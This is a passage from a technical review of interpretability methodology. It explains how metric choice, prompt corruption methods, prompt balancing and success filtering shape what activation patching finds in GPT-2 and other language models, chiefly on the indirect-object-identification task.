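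Rounding also affects small scores. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines the common procedure of ablating one edge at a time and scoring it by the KL divergence from the clean output. Most edges matter little, so their scores are tiny, and rounding errors can make some of them negative, although a true KL divergence cannot be. The errors occur in scores below about one millionth. They can change which minor edges pass a threshold, but they barely affect the ranking of the largest ones. They are worse in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small because scores in GPT-2 medium are typically smaller.

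### What Zhang and Nanda found

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes what activation patching finds. For IOI, they ran GPT-2 small on 500 prompts. Each corrupted prompt repeated the indirect object in place of the subject, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which made "John" the right answer. They restored the clean output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

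The logit difference, probability and KL divergence all detected the same five helpful heads. The logit difference and KL divergence also detected both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but probability missed 11.10. In the corrupted run, the original answer "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. To be detected, a negative head had to lower it by about 0.027, or nine-tenths of its value, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022.

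A slightly looser cut-off would have caught that head, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt with three unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability then missed both negative heads, which the logit difference still detected. The logit difference has no lower limit, so a head can push it down no matter how unlikely the answer already is.

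KL divergence can also miss heads. With only S1 and IO replaced by random names, the logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative heads. KL divergence detected the three name movers but neither negative head, and probability detected only name mover 9.9.

The metrics also gave different results for a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside functions. Zhang and Nanda patched each head separately at every position and found seven heads with the logit difference, three with KL divergence and two with probability. The two heads found with all three metrics, 3.0 and 3.6, are the ones earlier work had identified as moving the answer to the end of the prompt. For this task, the strongest components were clear from any of the metrics, and the choice of metric mainly affected which weaker ones were found.

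On factual recall, the choice of metric changed where in the prompt the important computation seemed to happen. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". At each token position, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. They then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

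| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise and measured probability when they concluded that the last subject token plays a special role in recalling facts. With the same kind of noise but the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The last token still mattered under both metrics, so this doesn't show that the original conclusion was wrong, but some of the contrast between the tokens came from the metric. When a probability is small, it rises exponentially with the logit, so it exaggerates strong effects compared with weak ones.

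Dividing by a probability can exaggerate the effect of patching even more. In their study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a metric that includes the change in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. If patching raises that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, this term is 99, although the probability rises by only about one percentage point. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the sharp peak that this metric gives for certain MLP layers in GPT-J and traced it largely to the small denominator.

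They recommend the logit difference, consider KL divergence reasonable and advise against probability. Their experiments tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The argument about the lower limit of probability doesn't depend on model size, but it does depend on the direction of patching. In a noising experiment, the right answer starts with a substantial probability, which has more room to fall.

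### Writing the name and preferring the name

Accuracy on IOI can be measured in two ways. Under generated scoring, the model must produce the right name as its most likely continuation. Under two-choice scoring, the right name only has to be more likely than the other name, which is the same as a positive logit difference. Mueller and colleagues report both for the MIB test prompts.

| Model | Generated | Two-choice |
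|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 100% |

The largest model almost never prefers the wrong person under two-choice scoring, even though it looks the worst at the task by generated accuracy. On the 29% of prompts it fails by generated accuracy, its most likely next word must have been something other than either name. This can happen because the prompt doesn't tell the model to answer with a name.

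Comparing only a few candidate answers can also make a model look more capable than it is, because guessing earns points. On MIB's four-way questions about the colour of an object, GPT-2 small scores 6% when it must generate the answer and 30% when only the four options count. Random guessing would score 25%, so a researcher has to compare the model's score with chance before looking for the circuit behind the skill.

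Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a generated score of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, with a range of 79.7% to 85.7% across five random samples of prompts. This score isn't comparable to the 99.3% in the original paper by Wang and colleagues, which is a two-choice score, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as consistent with Wang and colleagues.

Computing the logit difference on the prompts about "the keys" would show whether the model prefers the wrong name, which would be a failure of the IOI circuit, or just continues with a word that isn't a name.

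### Where the logit difference misleads

The cancellation that makes the metric specific can also hide a large change. In the made-up model above, lowering the logits of both names by 2 cut the probability of "Mary" from 67% to 26% and made "the" the most likely word, but the logit difference stayed at 2. A circuit could therefore match the full model's logit difference and still not produce a name. A similar effect occurs in real data, but in the other direction. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the subject, the logit difference barely changed, while the probability of the right name rose by ten percentage points. The added sentence seems mainly to have made the model more likely to say a name.

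Supporters of the logit difference can reply that it deliberately leaves out whether the model predicts a name at all. Predicting that a name comes next and selecting which name are different behaviours that probably involve different components. The metric is reasonable for studying how the model selects between the names. A claim that a circuit explains the model's whole prediction also needs a measure such as probability or KL divergence.

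The metric also depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. Suppose the logits are 16 for "Mary", the correct answer, 12.5 for "John" and 6 for "Fred", who isn't in the sentence. The logit difference is 3.5 against "John" but 10 against "Fred". A head that adds 2 to the logit of every name in the prompt contributes nothing to the first difference and 2 to the second. So a researcher who uses "Fred" will also find the components that detect which names have appeared.

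MIB uses the logit difference between the correct answer to the clean prompt and the correct answer to the corrupted prompt, so what the metric measures depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues say that no metric is perfect and that "the metric defines the task".

When a question has several wrong answers, a researcher can compare the right answer with all of them together. "Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching" does this for questions with four options, by measuring the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four. This captures components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options, which a researcher would miss by measuring only the correct answer's logit. The result also depends less on any one wrong answer.

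A third weakness is that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. The model usually favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run, so anything that flattens its output will raise the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that makes all tokens equally likely brings it to 0, which looks like half of the behaviour restored. But with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the probability of "Mary" would be only 0.002%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers' logits or log probabilities separately, to see whether the right answer improved or the wrong one simply got worse.

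More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics for every patching experiment, because running the model takes most of the compute and extra metrics add very little. Agreement between the metrics strengthens the evidence, and if they disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. *IBCircuit* also uses several metrics to compare discovery methods. On IOI, its circuits had both a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than those of ACDC as the number of edges fell, so the result doesn't depend on favouring one metric.

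A metric can also be a quantity inside the model. For example, to find the heads that control a name mover, a researcher can measure the name mover's attention to the indirect object instead of the later effect on the logits.

Using more metrics doesn't make up for an unsuitable pair of prompts. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, no single combination of metric and corruption method has recovered the full IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda missed name mover heads 9.6 and 10.0 with all three metrics when they changed only S2, but found both with the logit difference and KL divergence when they changed S1 and IO instead.

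## What does each way of corrupting a prompt reveal?

Activation patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, even if the model relies heavily on others. The researcher chooses that difference, and so decides what an experiment can find.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that depend on which leader the prompt names. It misses any component that makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one. A researcher can also keep the subject fixed and vary the question. If one prompt asks which city the Colosseum is in and the other asks which country, patching finds components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

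### Six corruptions of one sentence

An IOI prompt can be changed in many ways because it contains three names and a pattern of repetition. The table starts from the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The second column lists the corrupted prompt's names in order, and the last column describes the average we would expect for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on that prompt.

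| Corruption | Names | What changes | What stays fixed | Expected logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 replaced by IO | Mary, John, Mary | Which name is repeated, where its first mention stands, and the answer | The opening clause | Reversed |
| S2 replaced by a third name | Mary, John, Fred | No name is repeated | The opening clause | Near zero |
| IO and S1 exchanged | John, Mary, John | The places of the two names | The repeated name and the answer | Unchanged |
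| IO and S1 exchanged, and S2 replaced by IO | John, Mary, Mary | Which name is repeated, and the answer | The place of the repeated name's first mention | Reversed |
| Consistent new names | Alice, Bob, Bob | The names themselves | The pattern of repetition and all places | Near zero |
| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | The names, and no name is repeated | The rest of the wording | Near zero |

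"Near zero" holds only on average, since the model may find one name likelier than another in any sentence.

The first corruption produces another ordinary IOI prompt, with "John" as the right answer. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on clean prompts is 3.56, so the average on these corrupted prompts should be about −3.56. The gap between the two runs is then about 7.1, compared with about 3.6 for a corruption that brings the difference to zero. This matters because researchers usually report the effect of a patch as a share of the gap. Zhang and Nanda use

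effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference in each run. A patch that raises the logit difference by 1 scores 0.14 under the first corruption and 0.28 under the second. Scores from different corruptions are therefore not directly comparable. When IO and S1 merely change places, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero and the score means nothing.

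The first two corruptions also can't reveal computation that happens before S2. They change only S2, and each attention head uses information only from its own position and earlier ones, so every activation before S2 is the same in both runs and patching it has no effect. These corruptions therefore miss the work of the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which do their part of the IOI task at the word after S1. Wang and colleagues found these heads with prompts in which all three names were different.

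Replacing the names consistently with new ones, by contrast, reveals heads that copy specific names. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", the name movers copy "Alice" instead of "Mary", so patching them has a large effect. A head that only records where the repeated name first appeared should do the same thing on both prompts, so patching it should have little effect.

### Two meanings of "ABC"

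The label "ABC" stands for different corruptions in different papers. Wang and colleagues use it for prompts with three unrelated names (the last row of the table), which they needed for their mean ablations. Averaging a head's output over many prompts removes only the information that varies among them. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would blur the names but preserve the fact that one of them occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI prompt. Averaging over ABC prompts removes this fact too.

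In MIB, "ABC" (the second row of the table) means that only S2 changes, to a name that does not appear earlier in the sentence. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, make the same change, so that the prompt no longer favours either of the original names. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each head's output with a few learned features, on five ordinary prompts and five corrupted ones, then look for heads with features that appear only on the ordinary prompts. Although this method involves no patching, the result still depends on the corruption, because features that appear on both kinds of prompt don't count.

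Confusing the two meanings can change which components a circuit must include to pass a test. Suppose a component acts only before S2, for example by carrying the name "Mary" from the opening clause. Under MIB's version, its value is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, so leaving it out of the circuit doesn't affect the result. Under the version of Wang and colleagues, the replacement value comes from a sentence about Alice, so leaving the component out may make the answer wrong.

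MIB assigns each prompt a fixed counterfactual, so at least every method is tested with the same corruption. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) kept the fixed counterfactuals for a competition based on MIB. They describe the patching as pushing the model towards the opposite of its natural answer. This is only loosely true for IOI, because a sentence in which Fred gives a drink to either Mary or John has no opposite answer. Complete patching should therefore remove the preference for "Mary" without creating an equal preference for "John".

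### Separating the name from its place

Replacing S2 with IO changes both the repeated name, from "John" to "Mary", and the position of its first mention, from the second name in the sentence to the first. A head that responds to this corruption could be tracking either.

Wang and colleagues separated the two when they replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. They built these prompts from three changes:

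- Replacing both names with random ones, consistently, makes the information about the name irrelevant and leaves the information about its place correct.
- Exchanging IO and S1 leaves the repeated name correct but reverses its place.
- Replacing S2 with IO reverses both.

Combining these changes gives six datasets, including the unaltered one. The table shows each dataset's version of the same clean prompt, the logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured, and the value from their formula, 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok. S_pos is 1 if the information about position is original and −1 if it is reversed. S_tok is 1 if the information about the name is original, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is random.

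| Names in the altered prompt | S_pos | S_tok | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (unaltered) | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The sign of the result follows the place in all six rows. In the third row, the S-inhibition heads carry information that "Mary" is the repeated name, yet the model prefers "Mary" because the place information still points to John.

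The fourth row is more surprising because "Mary" is the right answer to both the clean and altered prompts, yet combining activations from the two runs makes the model prefer "John". On the altered prompt, the S-inhibition heads signal that the repeated name came first. In the clean prompt the first name is "Mary", so the name movers attend less to it. A corruption that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful for noising, because it can give two parts of the model conflicting information. It is of little use for denoising, because the corrupted run already gives the right answer.

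The formula fits well for something so simple, but every measured value is higher than predicted, by 0.28 on average. Adding that average to the formula as a constant would reduce the mean error to about 0.10. The gap is probably there because the patch affected only four heads. The rest of the model was still processing the clean prompt, and some of it may favour "Mary" without help from the S-inhibition heads.

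Wang and colleagues also tested what kind of position information the S-inhibition heads carry. They patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with a longer beginning, which moved all the names later but kept the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 without patching, so the heads don't seem to encode absolute position. Wang and colleagues expect that the heads mostly encode the distance between the two mentions, but did not establish how.

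The same method helped locate the source of this information. When they patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from prompts that reversed the place, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used prompts with a different repeated name in the same place, it fell less than 8% as much. These earlier heads therefore supply the place and hardly any of the name. The S-inhibition heads may get the name directly from S2, which they attend to.

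### Token replacement and Gaussian noise

All the corruptions so far replace words with other words. Meng and colleagues instead added random Gaussian noise to token embeddings. This method needs no second prompt, so it is easy to apply to any text.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with what they call symmetric token replacement, which replaces a word with a similar one. For IOI, they corrupted S2 either by replacing it with IO or by adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They detected heads with the same two-standard-deviation rule as in their comparison of metrics.

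| Corruption of S2 | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
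| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With the logit difference, noise and replacement detect the same heads except for 3.0, a duplicate token head in the published circuit that only noise detects. Noise therefore does slightly better than replacement on this metric. With the other two metrics, noise misses S-inhibition head 8.10 and name mover 9.9. Every detected head is in the published circuit, but no combination of method and metric finds more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads.

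The probability metric detects negative name mover 11.10 under noise but not under replacement, because noise lowers the average probability of the correct name only to 0.13, while replacement lowers it to 0.03.

#### The case against noise

The main objection to noise is that it produces embeddings absent from the model's training. The model's components may then behave in ways unrelated to the task, which researchers call off-distribution behaviour. Replacing S2 with IO avoids this problem because the result is an ordinary IOI prompt. Zhang and Nanda offer three pieces of evidence from IOI that they describe as tentative.

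Adding noise to the embeddings makes head 0.10, a duplicate token head, look harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embeddings directly. On clean prompts it attends from S2 to S1, but this attention largely disappears under noise.

Another piece of evidence comes from the name movers, which on average give 0.58 of their attention to IO on clean prompts. Replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the roles of the two names. Under noise, the name movers give 0.26 to IO and 0.21 to S1. This is weak evidence of damage by itself, because their attention would split in much the same way if noise merely hid which name was repeated.

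The result of restoring the S-inhibition heads is harder to explain that way. These heads send the name movers information about which name to avoid, so restoring their clean outputs should repair the prediction if the model lacked only that information. Under replacement, restoring them did repair the prediction, with an effect of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. Under noise, the effect was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

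#### Results on other tasks

For factual recall, the choice of corruption affected how localized the computation looked. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with replacement. Across groups of different sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They do not conclude that the results from noise are illusory.

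Noise doesn't always produce a sharper peak than replacement. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Researchers therefore can't correct for the choice of corruption by assuming that noise inflates every result by the same factor.

On the Greater-Than task, replacement looks clearly better than noise. Zhang and Nanda changed the last two digits of the starting year to "01" and, using the logit difference, detected heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4. Earlier studies with more elaborate methods had found the first four. With noise, they detected 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4, but also 0.9 and 8.10, and three other heads appeared harmful. One of those three, 6.1, appeared helpful when the metric was probability or KL divergence, so the noise results are poor evidence of its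 role.

The docstring task gave similarly scattered results. With the logit difference as the metric, noise detected 14 combinations of head and position, four of them harmful, while replacement detected seven. Both methods found the two best-established heads, 3.0 and 3.6.

#### When noise is still an option

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, and consider noise an alternative when no similar word exists or the replacement would have a different number of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because its effect depends heavily on its strength. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little to restore.

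Noise also complicates the logit difference, which needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one. A noisy prompt doesn't provide one, so Zhang and Nanda had to take it from the matching replacement prompt. Their comparison therefore depended on the prompt pairs that noise is supposed to make unnecessary.

Replacement reduces the off-distribution problem but doesn't eliminate it. The clean and corrupted runs are both normal, but the patched run mixes activations from two sentences, possibly in a combination that no single sentence would produce. The S-inhibition experiment above created such a mixture on purpose by combining one sentence's names with another's information about their places.

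### Which token to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda missed two of the three name movers when they corrupted S2, but found both when they replaced S1 and IO with random names and left S2 unchanged, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". With this corruption, the logit difference detected only name movers and negative name movers, missing the S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to S1 and IO gave exactly the same heads. Under noise, all three metrics found the three name movers.

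The circuit explains why the two experiments find such different heads. When "Mary" replaces S2, both original names remain in the prompt, but the name movers avoid "Mary" and copy "John". Restoring an S-inhibition head shifts several name movers away from "John" at once. Restoring a single name mover corrects only that head's contribution, while the others continue to copy "John". The detection rule may also contribute. It compares each head's effect with the spread across all heads, and the large effects of S-inhibition heads widen that spread, so 9.6 and 10.0 need larger effects to be detected.

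The prompt about Alice and Bob doesn't contain "Mary", so only restoring heads that carry the name itself can have much effect. Restoring the S-inhibition heads makes the name movers attend to the position "Mary" had in the clean prompt. That position now holds "Alice", so they copy "Alice", which doesn't raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". Restoring a name mover adds back its original output, which contains "Mary".

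With the logit difference as the metric and replacement as the corruption method, corrupting S2 identifies seven of the 26 heads in the published circuit, and corrupting S1 and IO identifies five. Together, the two experiments identify nine. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting different tokens where the task allows it.

Results from different corruptions are best kept separate. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied Mamba, a recurrent language model that processes text with a running state instead of attention. Their prompts name three people and then repeat two of the names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, so the recipient must be Lucas. They dropped the two-name version because it was so simple that its results misled them.

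One study used five corruptions. Three replace the person who should receive the gift with someone new, in the first, second or third place in the list. The other two change which people the second sentence mentions. The study reported results for each corruption separately because each affects different positions, and an average would hide these differences. To test which layers must pass information between positions, it searched for a small sufficient set of layers for every combination of corruption and template. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. This makes the finding about layer 39 much more reliable than it would be from one corruption, and suggests that the need for layer 0 depends on the particular prompts.

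### Choosing a corrupted prompt

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions, because patching usually copies activations position by position. For this reason, all names in MIB are single tokens in every model it tests, as Arad and colleagues note, and the two prompts in each of Zhang and Nanda's pairs of facts have the same length. Positions can matter across prompts as well as within a pair. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could use only three of their four templates when they averaged effects by position, because the names in the fourth were in different positions.

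The corruption should usually change the right answer or remove it, so that the patch has a visible effect. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso required the answer to change. The metric has to match the corruption. If "Alice" replaces "Mary" and John is still the giver, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "Alice", and the useful logit difference is between those two names. The usual comparison with "John" would miss part of the change.

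Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt when exploring a model, because they make it easier to tell what each component tracks. In their hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, corrupting "Nobel" and "Peace" together shows which components matter but not why. Corrupting one word at a time shows which component depends on which word. Small changes also leave less for denoising to restore, so single components are more likely to show an effect. They also do less damage in noising, which otherwise tends to flag too many components.

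They advise confirming a finished circuit with wide changes, which vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher replaces all components outside the circuit with their values on the corrupted prompts and checks that the behaviour survives. A narrow change makes this test too easy to pass. If only S2 differs, the components that process the opening clause keep their clean values even when patched, so a circuit that omits them will pass. Using three unrelated names changes those values too, so the circuit can no longer rely on them.

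## How are prompts balanced so that the model's own preferences cancel?

A model may favour one answer whatever the sentence says. In GPT-2 small, for example, the final layer normalization adds a constant that raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt. Word order can also matter. The research institute Ai2 tested facts that hold in both directions, such as two people being siblings, and found that models accept them more readily when the sentence puts the more common name first. If "Mary" is the right answer to every prompt in a test set, any preference for "Mary" raises the logit difference and makes the model look better at the task than it is.

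### Separating context from preference

Let c be the amount that the context adds to the right name relative to the wrong one, and let b be the amount by which the model favours "Mary" over "John" regardless of context. If the two simply add, then

logit difference when Mary is right = c + b

logit difference when John is right = c − b

If the context contributes c = 3.0 and the model's preference for "Mary" contributes b = 1.0, the score is 4.0 when "Mary" is the right answer and 2.0 when it is not. The mean of the two scores is the context's contribution, 3.0, and half the gap between them is the preference, 1.0. A researcher who tested only prompts with "Mary" as the answer would get 4.0 and overestimate the effect of the context by a third. If "Mary" is right on a share p of the prompts, the mean is c + (2p − 1)b, so it would be 3.6 with "Mary" right on 80% of them.

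The same calculation applies to single components. A head that always raises "Mary" by 0.5 contributes 0.5 when Mary is right and −0.5 when John is right, so its mean contribution is zero. A head that adds 1.5 to whichever name is right has a mean of 1.5. On the one-sided set, the first head would seem to supply an eighth of the 4.0 score. It may still affect what the model writes, but it doesn't help the model use the sentence to choose between the names.

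### Balancing names and order together

IOI prompts also vary in the order of the names. In the BABA order the right name comes second in the opening clause, and in the ABBA order it comes first. Suppose that coming second adds o = 0.5 to the right name's advantage, and coming first subtracts the same amount. With c and b as before, the two names give four prompts:

| Opening clause | Giver | Right answer | Order | Logit difference |
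|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | John | Mary | BABA | c + b + o = 4.5 |
| John and Mary | Mary | John | ABBA | c − b − o = 1.5 |
| Mary and John | John | Mary | ABBA | c + b − o = 3.5 |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | BABA | c − b + o = 2.5 |

If a researcher keeps the opening clause and changes only the giver, the pair has one prompt in each order, and its mean is 3.0. Exchanging the names throughout the sentence turns "Mary and John, John gave" into "John and Mary, Mary gave", and both are ABBA prompts. Their mean is 2.5, because the exchange cancels the preference for a name but leaves the effect of order. A set built from such pairs also needs equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts.

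Using all four prompts also lets the researcher calculate b and o separately, whereas a pair with a fixed opening clause gives only their sum. It averages out any effect of the opening clause as well, for example if the model performs better after "John and Mary" than after "Mary and John".

Wang and colleagues drew their names at random, which balances the set only on average, so some preference remains by chance. If the model's typical preference on a prompt is about 1.2 logits, the preference remaining in the mean over n independent prompts is about 1.2/√n. That is 0.05 logits for 500 prompts but 0.42 for eight, so explicit pairing matters most in small experiments.

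### Swapped pairs in practice

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, studies IOI in GPT-2 small with eight prompts. It uses each of four opening clauses twice, so that each of the two people is the indirect object once. The table rearranges its results by order, with the right answer in brackets.

| Opening clause | ABBA prompt | BABA prompt | Mean | Half the gap |
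|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3.20 (John) | 3.34 (Mary) | 3.27 | 0.07 |
| Tom and James | 2.71 (Tom) | 3.80 (James) | 3.25 | 0.54 |
| Dan and Sid | 1.72 (Dan) | 5.28 (Sid) | 3.50 | 1.78 |
| Martin and Amy | 2.60 (Martin) | 5.77 (Amy) | 4.18 | 1.58 |

The logit differences for single prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77, but the pair means range only from 3.25 to 4.18. The overall mean is 3.55, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on 100,000 prompts. The mean is 2.56 for the four ABBA prompts alone and 4.55 for the four BABA prompts. Eight prompts are too few to establish a general effect of order, and each pair changes both the correct name and the order.

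In the first pair, the constant in the final layer normalization favours "John" by about 1, which should make John's prompt score about 2 higher than Mary's. But the two scores are almost equal, so something else, possibly the order of the names, must favour "Mary" by about the same amount. Nearly equal scores therefore don't show that a model has no preferences, since two preferences can offset each other.

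Pairing also simplifies direct logit attribution, because the layer normalization constant is the same on every prompt and so cancels exactly within each pair. TransformerLens omits the constant and still gets the full mean of 3.552.

### Using each prompt as the other's corruption

The two prompts in such a pair differ only in S2, so each can serve as the corrupted version of the other. When TransformerLens uses them this way, the mean logit difference, measured against the clean answers, is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones.

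For a prompt with "Mary" as the answer, the clean score is c + b and the corrupted score is −(c − b). The gap is

(c + b) − [−(c − b)] = 2c

and the preference has disappeared. With Dan and Sid, the gap is 1.72 + 5.28 = 7.00 in both directions, although the clean scores differ by more than 3.

A constant preference cancels in activation patching even on a single prompt. The head that always raises "Mary" by 0.5 has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Balancing matters more for direct logit attribution, zero ablation and the plain logit difference, where the head's whole output affects the result. Patching in both directions is still useful, because a component may respond differently depending on which name is correct.

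Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use the same pairing on a different task, in which four instruction-tuned models judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. They apply the c and b calculation inside the model by splitting each studied component's activations on the two prompts into a midpoint, which the prompts share, and a contrast, which separates true from false.

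They also add up each component's effect on the true and the false statement, but a component counts as part of the core that carries the verdict only if its effect is reliably positive on both kinds of statement. A component that helped a lot on true statements and hurt a little on false ones would have a positive sum but fail this test. One or two neurons per model passed, and together they accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect.

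### Balancing classes and answer letters

Some tasks can't be balanced by simply swapping names. In the gender-bias task, the prompt names a profession and the model continues with "he" or "she". The task tests the association between profession and pronoun, so a general preference for "he" would confound the measurement. Hanna and colleagues generated 2,704 inputs and kept 986, with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped professions, so that a constant preference for either pronoun cancels in the mean.

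This is weaker than exchanging names, because the two halves contain different professions. If the female-stereotyped ones have stronger associations, the difference between the halves reflects both this imbalance and the model's preference for a pronoun. Balancing also removed 64% of the inputs.

In multiple-choice questions, a model may favour a letter or a position in the list. Mueller and colleagues randomise the position of the right answer in their questions about an object's colour. Their public test set has only 50 questions with four options each, so each position is right 12.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Putting the right answer in each position equally often would be safer in a set this small.

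They also provide altered versions of each question, which help show what a model's success depends on. The table gives the accuracy of generated answers. "Random letters" replaces A, B, C and D with a sequence such as E, Z, F and L.

| Model | Original | Answer moved | Random letters | Object changed | Colour changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 94% | 90% | 70% | 72% | 96% |
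| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 100% | 70% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Moving the correct answer to a different position makes almost no difference to any of the three models. They may still prefer some positions, but rarely strongly enough to change which option they choose. Unfamiliar letters are a bigger problem, especially for Qwen. Because the models generate their answers freely, some of these failures may be responses in another format rather than wrong choices.

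Llama also seems to have a preference that shuffling letters and positions can't cancel. Changing only the object or only the colour can produce a question that begins "A banana is pink", while changing both can produce "A banana is yellow". Llama does much worse when only one is changed, probably because its knowledge of real colours competes with what the question states. To cancel this preference, a researcher would also have to balance true and false statements.

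### Dropping prompts the model gets wrong

Researchers often remove the prompts on which the model fails. Hanna and colleagues did so for a task in which GPT-2 small must name the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds. The task is hard for small models, so they kept only the 198 inputs on which the probability of right answers exceeded that of wrong answers by at least 0.1.

Filtering removes prompts that the model gets wrong, where there is no successful behaviour for the circuit to explain. It also helps avoid unstable patching scores, which occur when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. Mueller and colleagues say that the model should perform well on the counterfactual prompts too. By that standard, random letters are a poor counterfactual for Qwen.

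But a circuit found on the prompts that remain after filtering explains only how the model succeeds, not how it handles the task in general. The excluded prompts are also seldom a random sample. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) ran GPT-2 small on about 9 million BABA prompts, covering all combinations of the original names, places and objects. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.35% of them, or about 125,000 prompts, and many of these had Lisa as the subject. When Lisa was the subject, the mean logit difference was 0.02 with Katie as the indirect object and 1.82 with the other names.

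A success filter would remove many of the prompts about Lisa, and with them the evidence that the mechanism works poorly for that name. The model might favour "Lisa", or it might be bad at detecting that "Lisa" is repeated. Swapping the names would help distinguish these explanations, because of the two, only a general preference for "Lisa" should produce unusually high scores when Lisa is the indirect object. The larger models, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, failed on only 0.04% and 0.06% of prompts, with no obvious pattern by name, so a filter would matter much less for them.

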